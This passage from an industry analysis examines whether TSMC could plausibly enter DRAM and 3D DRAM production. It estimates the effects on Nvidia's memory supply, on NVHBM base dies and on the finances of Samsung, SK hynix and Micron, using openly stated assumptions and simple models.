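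3D DRAM would take longer. If TSMC had convincing samples by the middle of 2029 and needed 18 months to reach mass production, output would begin at the end of 2030, with useful volumes in 2031. This schedule assumes that customers could test the chips during those 18 months, and it puts TSMC level with SK hynix, which has already built prototypes. If TSMC instead started production two years after SK hynix's target and then needed a year for approval, its chips would start to matter in about 2034. Even under the longest forecast, the shortage would end before both dates.

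In all these cases the manufacturing process, rather than the fab, would delay 3D DRAM, because a new fab begun in January 2027 could be finished by the end of 2029. TSMC would therefore gain little by rushing to buy a plant. Its reported interest in one would make more sense if it wanted flat DRAM soon, or if "3D DRAM" meant finished DRAM stacked on a processor. The targets in 快科技's article, about three times the bandwidth of HBM5E and less than one picojoule per bit, also suggest stacking, because both concern moving data rather than storing more of it. It seems feasible for TSMC to stack finished DRAM by 2029, but not to mass-produce 100 layers of cells by then.

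The first fab would also be small compared with the market. At 30,000 wafers a month and 32,000 gigabits per wafer, it would produce about 2.9 billion gigabits a quarter. TrendForce's revenue figure and Counterpoint's average price imply that the industry sold about 101 billion gigabits in the third quarter of 2026, so the fab would have added just under 3% to that total.

### Joint development, a pilot line or the control chip

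TSMC could spend far less by building a pilot line first. A line with 30,000 square feet of cleanroom, a tenth of Tongluo's, would cost about $1 billion at the Singapore rate. TSMC could use it to learn whether its engineers can build a tall stack with an acceptable yield, and Nvidia could test the chips before either company paid for a fab.

Joint development would fill the largest gap in TSMC's knowledge, as the agreement with Fujitsu did in 1996. SK hynix already works with TSMC and needs logic for its own 3D DRAM, but it would have little reason to teach a future competitor how to make the cells. Kioxia might be more willing because it has no DRAM business to protect. It also has a 3D DRAM prototype and knows how to mass-produce layered flash memory. No report has linked Kioxia to the project.

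Making only the control chip would be the safest choice for TSMC. It could use its existing logic fabs and avoid the capacitors and the heat problem. The orders could be large, because bonding whole wafers requires one control wafer for every memory wafer, so a producer making 100,000 3D DRAM wafers a month would need 100,000 control wafers. Samsung has its own foundry, but SK hynix and Micron could become customers and still make all their memory cells themselves.

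## How far TSMC memory would reduce Nvidia's dependence on its suppliers

Nvidia already has very large orders with its memory suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, an increase "primarily related to the procurement of memory", according to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. The new memory orders were probably somewhat smaller than the full $160 billion increase, because Nvidia attributes only most of it to memory. *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the memory commitments at up to the full amount, including a supply agreement with SK hynix.

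A quarter later, Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* and Schilling in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nvidia had therefore added another $111 billion of orders in the months just before The Information's report.

Nvidia would find it hard to spend even the $160 billion on HBM alone. Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK hynix imply worldwide HBM revenue of about $20 billion in the third quarter, if Micron kept its earlier share of 18%. At that rate, $160 billion would buy all the HBM sold worldwide for two years. The orders must therefore run for a long time, include a lot of ordinary DRAM or allow for higher prices. Nvidia says they cover demand for "the next several years".

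### What goes into an Nvidia system

The amount of HBM in each Nvidia accelerator has grown quickly. The H100 had 80 gigabytes and its successor, the B200, has 192, according to freeCodeCamp's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture*. The later B300 has 288 gigabytes in eight stacks. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes stacks from Micron, each with 12 DRAM chips on a base die, so one accelerator needs 96 working DRAM chips.

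Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, which entered full production in 2026, also have 288 gigabytes of memory each, but use the faster HBM4. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 of these accelerators with 36 central processors. It contains about 21 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of LPDDR, so LPDDR makes up nearly three quarters of its memory.

At the third-quarter average of $15 per gigabyte, those 75 terabytes would cost about $1.1 million. That would be 22% of the price of a rack at an assumed $5 million, or 15% at an assumed $7.5 million. But Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the July quarter. If it earned the same margin on a $5 million rack, all the components, including the processors, would have to cost only $1.25 million. Nvidia must therefore be charging more than $5 million, paying much less than $15 per gigabyte, or both. Long-term contracts with price ceilings would explain a lower memory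 price.

Nvidia does not disclose how it divides its orders among the three producers. In January 2026, the Korean press reported that SK hynix had about two thirds of the HBM4 orders for Rubin. The split has probably evened out since then, because SK hynix had trouble with its HBM4 and Samsung appears to have overtaken it in HBM revenue.

The totals also don't show how much Nvidia has paid in advance. In late 2023, Korean newspapers reported that Nvidia had made prepayments of roughly $540 million to $770 million to SK hynix and Micron for HBM3E. A prepayment gives a producer cash to expand and makes it costly for Nvidia to leave that producer.

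So far Nvidia has coped well with high memory prices. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have been told of AI server price increases above 15%, tied to memory costs. According to Shilov, rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Because Nvidia can pass on costs and keep a 75% margin, a memory shortage threatens it more than high prices do. CIO Dive reports that Nvidia expects the bottleneck to last through the end of fiscal 2028, years before TSMC could ship 3D DRAM.

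### NVHBM and control of the base die

Nvidia can gain more control over its memory without manufacturing it. On 26 August 2026 it announced NVHBM, which moves the memory controller, the circuit that schedules every read and write, from the processor into the base die of the HBM stack. Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% lower HBM power consumption than standard HBM4E, with up to 25% more room on the processor for computing. In Nvidia's example, the power saved in a one-gigawatt data centre would support 15,000 more accelerators of 2,000 watts each. Such a data centre could power at most 500,000 of them, so the gain is about 3%.

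Nvidia's announcement of custom high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was aimed at companies that design their own accelerators and connect them to Nvidia's racks through the NVLink Fusion programme. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, is the first. *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) points out that almost nobody else is allowed to buy the memory. But Nvidia also plans to use the same technology in its own future processors, probably including Feynman, which will have custom HBM according to *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Mujtaba).

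Nvidia's request that the three producers use TSMC's process became public in October, when the Seoul Economic Daily reported it (as cited in Reuters, *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips*, 2026). Nvidia also asked them to use 1c DRAM for the memory chips above the base die. Samsung agreed after an internal review. It will keep using its own methods for standard HBM and for other customers' custom HBM, and is considering whether its own foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity.

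Reuters cites no sources of its own, so all of this comes from one newspaper's industry sources. Samsung declined to comment when 郑 asked whether the report was true (*英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?*, 2026). A month earlier, 권 had reported that Samsung was keeping TSMC's process as an option but had no firm contract. The October story is a plausible next step and fits Nvidia's public description of NVHBM.

Nvidia wants a single process because the producers make base dies in different ways. Stacks with the same design can therefore perform differently, and Nvidia has to test each supplier's version separately (張, 2026, *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*). A TrendForce analyst told 郑 that the base die's stability directly affects the performance of the whole stack. Each producer currently designs its own base die and either makes it or orders it from TSMC. With custom HBM, the producers and their customers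 will design it together.

This would make it easier for Nvidia to switch among the three producers. If SK hynix's stacks ran late, Nvidia could move orders to Samsung or Micron with less redesign and testing. In the opinion piece *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, 陳 (2026) expects the arrangement to secure large orders for SK hynix but limit what it can charge, and perhaps to give TSMC's packaging methods a growing role in DRAM stacking.

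Weng (2026) argues in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* that NVHBM is a managed form of the custom HBM that already existed, and that Nvidia is using it to influence how other companies' AI chips connect to memory. If Amazon designs an accelerator around Nvidia's memory controller, Nvidia gains some control over a product that competes with its own.

But easier switching doesn't increase the supply of DRAM. Nvidia can move an order from one producer to another only if the second has chips to spare, and none does when all three are sold out. NVHBM therefore helps Nvidia most when supply is adequate and one producer has a technical problem, and least in a general shortage like the present one.

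NVHBM could make it easier for TSMC to enter the memory market later. A base die with Nvidia's controller and a fixed connection to the DRAM above it would give a new supplier a clear design target. TSMC would still have to meet the electrical and thermal requirements, but it would already be making the base die and so would know it better than any other new supplier.

### What 3D DRAM from TSMC could replace

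TSMC's 3D DRAM would be most valuable inside HBM stacks, where it would directly replace the producers' DRAM chips. TSMC would then supply every chip in the accelerator. HBM is also the hardest use, and NVHBM would make it harder because its base die does more work and gives off more heat.

LPDDR would be easier to replace. The central processors need a lot of memory at moderate speed, and a denser chip would help even without thousands of connections. But LPDDR is a standard product that the three producers make in very large volumes. Once the shortage ended, TSMC would have to match their cost per gigabyte, or Nvidia would have to pay extra for the security of another supplier.

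Nvidia could also add a layer of memory directly above or below the processor. Suppose that flat DRAM stores 0.5 gigabits per square millimetre, the first 3D DRAM stores a third more, and it covers two processor dies of 800 square millimetres each:

1,600 × 0.5 × 4/3 ≈ 1,067 gigabits, or about 133 gigabytes

This is less than half of the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a Rubin accelerator, so one such layer could supplement HBM but not replace it. It would be useful for data that the processor needs constantly, because the connections would be short and numerous. Nvidia may not need TSMC's memory cells for this either. 권 reports that SK hynix's American subsidiary has been hiring engineers to work with an American customer on designing logic dies for 3D stacked DRAM, but does not identify the customer or the foundry.

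Nvidia's dependence on its suppliers would be affected as much by the volume of memory TSMC made as by the type. The hypothetical first fab discussed above, with 30,000 wafers a month, would produce about 360 million gigabytes a quarter. That would be enough for 4,800 Vera Rubin racks if 3D DRAM could replace both their HBM and their LPDDR. At $5 million to $7.5 million each, the racks would bring Nvidia $24–36 billion. Its data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so the fab would supply the memory for roughly a fifth to a third of that business. The proportion would be smaller by the early 2030s if Nvidia kept growing or put more memory in each rack.

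A fab of that size would help Nvidia when one of the three producers had trouble with a new generation of memory, but it could not meet Nvidia's memory needs on its own.

### The bargaining value of an alternative

TSMC might help Nvidia in negotiations without shipping any memory, because a seller who thinks the buyer has an alternative will ask for less.

Suppose that Nvidia is negotiating with one producer, whose cost is $2 per gigabyte. Nvidia would lose $28 of profit for every gigabyte it failed to get, so that is the most it would pay. If the two split the difference, the price is $15. Now suppose that TSMC might be able to supply the same memory for $10. If the talks fail, Nvidia will pay $10 if TSMC delivers and lose $28 if it doesn't. With p as the chance that TSMC delivers:

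highest acceptable price = 10p + 28(1 − p) = 28 − 18p

agreed price = (2 + 28 − 18p) / 2 = 15 − 9p

| Chance that TSMC delivers | Most that Nvidia would pay | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $28.00 | $15.00 |
| 5% | $27.10 | $14.55 |
| 20% | $24.40 | $13.20 |
| 50% | $19.00 | $10.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $6.00 |

If Nvidia and a memory producer both put the chance of TSMC entering the memory market at 20% when they sign a contract, Nvidia saves $1.80 per gigabyte, or 12%, even if TSMC never makes a memory chip.

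The saving applies only to years in which TSMC could deliver. In a contract for equal volumes from 2027 to 2032, a 20% chance that TSMC could deliver in the last two years would lower the average price by $0.60, or 4%. On $160 billion of such contracts, that is $6.4 billion, several times the roughly $1 billion cost of a pilot line. Nvidia could therefore have good reason to pay for development at TSMC even if it thought a full fab unlikely.

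A threat to buy from TSMC works much less well in a sold-out market. In the example, the producer earns nothing if the talks fail. But if another customer will pay $15 for the same output, the producer has no reason to accept $13.20 from Nvidia. NVHBM stacks would be harder to sell elsewhere, but the producer could use the wafers for server memory instead. The threat becomes more effective only as other buyers' demand weakens, when Nvidia will have less trouble getting memory anyway.

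TSMC's statement weakens the threat further. The memory producers know how hard 3D DRAM is, and SK hynix works closely with TSMC, so they are unlikely to think TSMC has a high chance of delivering it by the early 2030s. They also have reason to discount the rumour, because Nvidia would benefit from it whether or not TSMC was serious. And Nvidia has just added $111 billion of supply commitments, probably including a great deal of memory, so it doesn't look ready to leave them.

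Nvidia could make its threat to buy memory from TSMC more credible by paying a deposit for a fab, placing a firm order for several years of output or funding working test chips. The chance of TSMC delivering memory in volume by 2031 currently seems to be 5% or less, which would save Nvidia about 1% on the six-year contract.

### Greater dependence on TSMC and Taiwan

Buying memory from TSMC would also make Nvidia more dependent on the supplier it would find hardest to replace. If Samsung raises its HBM price too far, Nvidia can try SK hynix or Micron, but it has no comparable alternative to TSMC for its most advanced processors. If TSMC supplied memory as well, a dispute over memory could affect processors and packaging too, and TSMC could require Nvidia to buy its memory in order to get scarce processor capacity.

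NVHBM already increases this dependence. Suppose a base die covers 120 square millimetres and a processor die covers 800. A wafer would then hold about 530 base dies or 65 processor dies, ignoring faulty ones. An accelerator with eight stacks and two processor dies, like Rubin, would need about 1.5% of a wafer for its base dies, roughly half the 3.1% it would need for its processors. If Nvidia made its processors with the same 3-nanometre process, the base dies would increase the number of those wafers it needs by roughly 50%, at a time when many other companies want them.

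A shortage of base dies would also hold up all three producers at once. This risk comes from making their stacks interchangeable, and it makes Samsung's reported interest in using its own foundry as a backup valuable to Nvidia. But a base die from a different process could bring back the variation that Nvidia wanted to remove.

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, where an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop production. A long stoppage there would halt production of Nvidia's accelerators whoever made the memory, because Nvidia can't use memory without processors. Micron also makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan, so some of the memory supply is exposed to the same events. Moving a fifth of Nvidia's memory purchases to TSMC would add little to the damage from a complete stoppage. It would matter more in a shorter one, for example if an earthquake closed only TSMC's memory fab,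 though Nvidia could still buy from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

The commercial risk is therefore the stronger objection, and it depends on how much Nvidia buys. If TSMC supplied a small share at a fixed price, Nvidia would gain a fourth source and keep the competition among the other three. If Nvidia relied on TSMC for most of its memory, it would have replaced three competing suppliers with one that already makes its processors. Nvidia could limit the danger by owning the chip design and the right to move it to another manufacturer, but 3D DRAM would depend so heavily on the factory's process that moving it could take years. Nvidia could also ask TSMC to build the memory fab in the United States or Japan, where TSMC already has plants. That would protect the memory supply from an earthquake in Taiwan, but most of the processors that use the memory would still be made there.

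## What entry would change for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

Nvidia needs Samsung, SK hynix and Micron more than they currently need Nvidia. The three companies sell every chip they can make, mostly to other customers, and are earning record profits. If TSMC entered the market, lower prices on their sales to other customers would probably hurt them more than losing Nvidia orders.

### Earnings and reliance on Nvidia

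Samsung's memory revenue reached 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*), or about $105 billion at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won. Micron's revenue was $54.2 billion in its most recent quarter, from June to August (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). All three companies' figures include flash memory.

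| | Memory revenue in the quarter | Operating margin | HBM as a share of memory revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $105 billion | 72% (whole chip division) | about 8% |
| SK hynix | $79 billion | 80% | about 10% |
| Micron | $54 billion | 81% | about 7% |

The HBM shares are based on Bernstein's estimates and, for Micron, on the assumption that it kept 18% of the HBM market. They show only roughly how much each company relies on Nvidia, because Nvidia also buys a lot of LPDDR and other customers buy HBM too.

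Samsung's quarterly report allows a firmer estimate of its direct sales to Nvidia, which were less than 5% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and at most about 7% of its memory revenue. Samsung's five largest customers, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and two Asian distributors, together account for about 24% of its revenue, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. Nvidia isn't among them, so it must buy less than the smallest of the five, whose share can't exceed a fifth of that 24%.

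Judging by its accounts, Nvidia provided at most about 12% of the three producers' combined revenue. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. If its gross margin was still 75%, everything it sold cost it about $29 billion, including processors and packaging. The three producers' combined revenue was about $238 billion, so Nvidia's share would have reached 12% only if it had spent the whole $29 billion on memory. The true figure could be somewhat different because Nvidia also buys memory for later use, and server makers buy some of the memory that goes into its systems.

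The producers could easily replace lost Nvidia orders today. SK hynix's managers said on an October earnings call that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply, according to Wallstreetcn. Nvidia's orders would matter much more in a slump, because its long-term commitments would continue while other customers cut back.

### How much TSMC could lower prices

If TSMC never enters, the price of memory will depend on AI demand, CXMT and the fabs already under construction. For the other two cases, suppose that the number of bits sold grows by 20% a year until 2031, that each 1% of extra supply lowers the price by 2%, and that the existing producers don't cut output in response.

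| | Small custom product for Nvidia | Volume producer with 5% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's wafers per month | 30,000 | about 140,000 |
| Extra supply | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Change in price | −2% | −10% |
| Change in producers' profit, if their margin was 80% | −3% | −12% |
| Change in producers' profit, if their margin was 25% | −9% | −39% |

These are inferences from assumed numbers, and none of the coverage of The Information's report includes a comparable forecast. The least certain assumption is how the market would respond to extra supply. Still, the same percentage fall in price wipes out over three times as large a share of profit at a 25% margin as at an 80% margin. The timing of TSMC's entry would therefore matter as much as its size, and an entry after 2030 could easily coincide with weaker prices.

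A custom product's effect on the market would also differ from that shown in the table if Nvidia used it to add memory to each system. The producers would then lose no orders, and the price might not fall.

### Samsung: memory, logic and packaging from one company

Samsung is the only one of the three with a large foundry, so only it can offer an AI chip designer the processor, HBM and packaging together. If the finished unit fails, Samsung can't blame another manufacturer. It can also adjust the base die and the memory to suit each other without sharing its designs outside the company.

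Samsung's foundry business is still small next to its memory business. Only 6.4 trillion won, or about 4%, of the chip division's third-quarter revenue came from outside memory, and that includes chips Samsung designs itself. Its foundry contract with Tesla, which runs until 2033, is worth $16.5 billion, as much as the memory business brought in over about two weeks.

Samsung's best argument for its foundry may be that it also makes memory. An AI chip designer that can't get enough HBM has good reason to consider a supplier that makes both memory and logic chips. It isn't clear how many foundry orders Samsung has won this way, but 박 reports that it was winning orders for 2-nanometre chips from customers including large cloud companies. If TSMC could also supply memory, Samsung would have to compete more on the quality and yield of its logic chips, where TSMC is stronger.

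Samsung's foundry also depends partly on the company's memory division. Samsung (2025) made a stable supply of HBM4 base dies one of the foundry's priorities for 2026, along with 2-nanometre chips and the opening of its plant in Taylor, Texas. Base dies then helped improve the foundry's results in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung has reportedly agreed to use TSMC's process for NVHBM, and so has given up some of this base-die work even though TSMC makes no memory.

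If TSMC never enters the memory market, Samsung will remain the only company with a combined offer, although it will be less attractive once memory is easy to buy. Samsung could also continue to gain on SK hynix as a supplier to Nvidia. It began supplying Nvidia with HBM3E only in 2025, after long doubts about whether its chips would pass Nvidia's tests, according to Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025). By August 2026 it was expected to triple its HBM4 sales in a single quarter, according to S&P Global (2026).

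If TSMC made only a small custom product for Nvidia, Samsung would lose little volume. Samsung's foundry business might benefit, because Nvidia's competitors could worry that TSMC was favouring Nvidia and move some of their orders to Samsung. That is speculative, since TSMC already gives Nvidia a great deal of scarce capacity and its other customers have mostly stayed.

The third case, in which TSMC sells memory to all its foundry customers, would be much worse for Samsung. It would lose its clearest advantage in logic while earning less from memory. A 10% fall in memory prices would cut its memory revenue by about 14 trillion won in a quarter like the last one. Cheaper memory would help Samsung's phone, television and appliance division, which lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter. But that division's total revenue was only 52.1 trillion won, so it couldn't save nearly enough on memory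 to make up for the lost memory revenue.

### SK hynix: from partner to rival

SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E. In April 2024 it announced an agreement with TSMC to use TSMC's logic process for the HBM4 base die and to make its memory work better with TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC supplies SK hynix with base dies and later packages its finished stacks.

In a dispute, TSMC could delay SK hynix's base dies or give its stacks less attention when testing new packages. SK hynix could send fewer stacks to TSMC's customers, or withhold early samples and the data on heat and size that TSMC needs to design its packages. It could also have another foundry make the control wafers for its own 3D DRAM.

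SK hynix and TSMC would each lose revenue by withholding supply. At $15 per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a Rubin accelerator would cost about $4,300. The accelerator's processors and base dies would use less than 5% of a wafer, worth roughly $900 at an assumed $20,000 per wafer, and TSMC would also lose the packaging work. SK hynix would therefore lose more revenue per accelerator, but it could sell its DRAM wafers elsewhere during a shortage, and TSMC has other customers for its processor wafers. Nvidia would lose by far the most, about $70,000 per accelerator based on a $5 million rack, so it would press both companies to keep supplying.

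A gradual loss of trust seems more likely than an open refusal to supply. TSMC sees SK hynix's base-die designs and learns early how many stacks customers plan to use. If TSMC also ran a DRAM project, SK hynix would have to consider whether this information could reach the project's team. Foundries routinely protect one customer's secrets from another, but they usually have no product of their own that would benefit from a leak. Apple faced a similar problem when Samsung made its phone processors while selling competing phones. Apple began moving those orders to TSMC in 2014.

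SK hynix could return to making simpler base dies itself, but these would fall short of what Nvidia wants for NVHBM. Samsung's foundry would be an awkward alternative because Samsung is SK hynix's largest rival. Intel is another possibility, though switching foundries would require a new design and new tests.

SK hynix may soon need more base dies. Some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are considering HBM stacks with eight DRAM chips instead of twelve. SK hynix's managers said on the October call that customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. With 96 DRAM chips, a producer can make eight stacks of twelve or twelve stacks of eight. The second option needs 50% more base dies, so a DRAM shortage can increase SK hynix's reliance on TSMC.

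If TSMC does not enter, it and SK hynix would probably grow closer, especially if SK hynix orders its 3D DRAM control wafers from TSMC. A custom TSMC product could help or hurt SK hynix. SK hynix would gain a customer if it supplied the memory cells as TSMC's partner. If TSMC developed the cells alone or with another company, SK hynix would lose some Nvidia orders and have reason to share less with TSMC. The loss of volume would be modest, since HBM sales to all customers make up only about a tenth of SK hynix's revenue.

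If TSMC made 3D DRAM in volume after 2030, it would be a more serious rival to SK hynix than to Samsung. SK hynix earns almost all its money from memory, and it would be competing with the company that packages much of its most advanced product. TSMC could offer customers a discount for buying its memory and packaging together. It could also design new packages around its own memory first, which would leave SK hynix months behind. Competition authorities might object, but a case could take years.

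### Micron: American fabs and Taiwanese engineers

Micron is the smallest of the three in HBM, and most of its growth comes from ordinary memory. Revenue in its core data-centre unit rose more than elevenfold in a year to $18 billion, with an operating margin of 85%. Micron has contracted most of its HBM supply for 2027, and 박 reports that the company expects higher HBM prices to narrow the profit gap with ordinary DRAM.

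Micron is the only one of the three that makes DRAM in the United States. In June 2025 it announced plans to spend about $200 billion there, $150 billion of it on manufacturing and the rest on research. The plans include two fabs in Idaho and up to four in New York, where it expects the first output around 2030. But most of its DRAM comes from Taiwan and Japan, and the plant it bought at Tongluo will increase its reliance on Taiwan before the New York fabs can reduce it.

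Micron could also lose people to TSMC in Taiwan. Both companies have large operations around Taichung, so an engineer could change employers without moving. Hsu's career shows that TSMC is willing to hire from Micron. TSMC would most want people who know how to raise DRAM yields and find defects, and Micron needs the same people to get Tongluo running. Even if few of them left, Micron might have to pay more to keep the others.

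TSMC would have to be careful about hiring engineers from Micron's Taiwanese business. Another Taiwanese foundry, United Microelectronics (UMC), hired engineers from there to work on DRAM for a Chinese company, and some had taken Micron's files with them. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. TSMC could still legally hire experienced engineers for their general skills, but it couldn't use Micron's confidential process. Micron also does much of its process development outside Taiwan, so its Taiwanese staff may know more about running a process than designing one.

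US policy gives Micron a cost advantage. The government awarded it up to about $6.4 billion in grants, and a 2025 tax law raised the credit for chip plants to 35% of the qualifying investment. On a $10.3 billion fab, the credit could be worth up to $3.6 billion. To qualify, construction has to start by the end of 2026, so a TSMC memory fab with no site yet would almost certainly miss the deadline unless Congress extended it. TSMC has received similar support for its logic fabs in Arizona, which suggests that the government would be willing to subsidise memory there too.

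Tariffs are a less certain advantage for Micron. A tariff on imported memory would help it only with the chips it makes in America, and much of the memory in AI servers is imported inside finished systems. Nvidia might also find it politically useful to buy American memory, but it still needs chips that pass its tests.

If TSMC stays out, Micron's main risk is that its new fabs will open just as the shortage ends. A custom TSMC product might hurt Micron's sales to Nvidia more than Samsung's or SK hynix's. Nvidia would have four suppliers and could drop one, and Micron, the smallest, would be the easiest to replace. But Nvidia may want an American supplier, and any loss would do limited damage to Micron's total sales because HBM is a small part of its revenue.

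If TSMC became a volume producer after 2030, it would add supply while Micron was still filling the New York fabs. Micron has no phone or foundry business to cushion a fall in memory prices. It could delay the later New York fabs, which would protect prices but leave part of the market to TSMC. Micron also plans to have TSMC make its base dies from HBM4E onwards, so it would face a smaller version of SK hynix's problem.

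### Comments and share prices

None of the three producers appears to have commented publicly on The Information's report. Samsung and SK hynix had held their earnings calls about a week before it came out, and Micron had announced its results at the end of September. Micron will probably be the first to face analysts' questions about the report, when it announces its next results in December.

Share prices offer little help in judging the report's effect, because the wider market was also moving sharply. On Thursday 5 November, the day before the report, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a sell-off of AI shares, according to The Next Web. On Friday morning, Taiwan's market fell by a record 3,700 points and TSMC's shares briefly fell by the daily limit, according to headlines on Newtalk. Later that day, American chip shares recovered, and TSMC's rose about two percentage points more than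 the index.

That extra gain is easy to overinterpret. If TSMC's shares normally moved one and a half times as much as the index, the index's rise alone would explain all of it:

6.33% − 1.5 × 4.21% ≈ 0%

The timing makes the problem worse for Samsung and SK hynix. The Korean market had closed for the weekend when the report came out, so their shares could not react until Monday 9 November. By then, investors in Seoul also had to consider Friday's US recovery and the strong US jobs figures behind it. Micron's shares could react on Friday, but they were trading during the same recovery.

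Any reasonable reaction to the report would also have been small. Suppose investors saw a 10% chance that TSMC would become a volume producer and reduce a memory company's later profits by 39%. If those profits made up half the value of the company's shares, the shares should have fallen by about 2%. A 2% fall would be very hard to pick out in a market where SK hynix's shares had risen 10.89% in one day after its results on 28 October.

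### How the producers could respond

The producers can afford to work faster on 3D DRAM. Samsung spent 41.8 trillion won on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) to shareholders for the year, more than seven times the estimated cost of a new fab, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. But more money can't remove all the delays, because engineers have to make and test each new version of the chip before they know what to change. The best reason to speed up is competition among the three producers, since any of them could have 3D DRAM before TSMC.

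Long contracts are a more immediate defence. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. They usually last five years, and the company is already discussing longer terms with some customers, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Wallstreetcn adds that the contracts set a price range and require deposits. The range presumably includes a minimum price, which would give SK hynix some protection in a slump that a price ceiling alone wouldn't.

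A five-year contract signed in 2026 would end in 2031, about the earliest TSMC could have 3D DRAM to sell. Customers could then use TSMC's offer to negotiate a lower price. If SK hynix can extend its contracts by two or three years now, while memory is scarce, TSMC will have fewer customers to win at the start. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. Samsung also has multi-year memory contracts with several global customers.

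All three have reasons to add capacity whatever TSMC does. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028. Samsung is increasing its investment, according to an account on East Money of its earnings call. SK hynix plans to bring its M15X fab to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to spend significantly more in 2027, partly on its first fab at Yongin. Its managers argue that more fabs don't necessarily mean much more supply, because advanced memory takes more work to make and each new process adds fewer bits. That is partly true, but the company also has an incentive to reassure investors who might worry about a glut.

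Each producer could offer Nvidia something different in return for closer ties. SK hynix could offer to develop custom 3D DRAM with Nvidia and TSMC, which would remove much of Nvidia's reason to support a separate TSMC project. Samsung could reserve more HBM for Nvidia in return for foundry orders. Micron could offer output from its American fabs. But a producer that relied heavily on Nvidia would give up some of the freedom it has now, when other customers are waiting to buy whatever Nvidia doesn't take.

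New capacity is probably the strongest deterrent to TSMC's entry. By the earlier estimate, a 3D DRAM fab with good yields would earn TSMC less than a 3-nanometre logic fab if memory fell below $6 per gigabyte. If the fabs due from 2028 bring the price back near its 2025 level of about $3.40, TSMC would have little reason to build a memory fab unless Nvidia guaranteed the fab's income. At that price, the producers would also lose most of the profits that made their market attractive.
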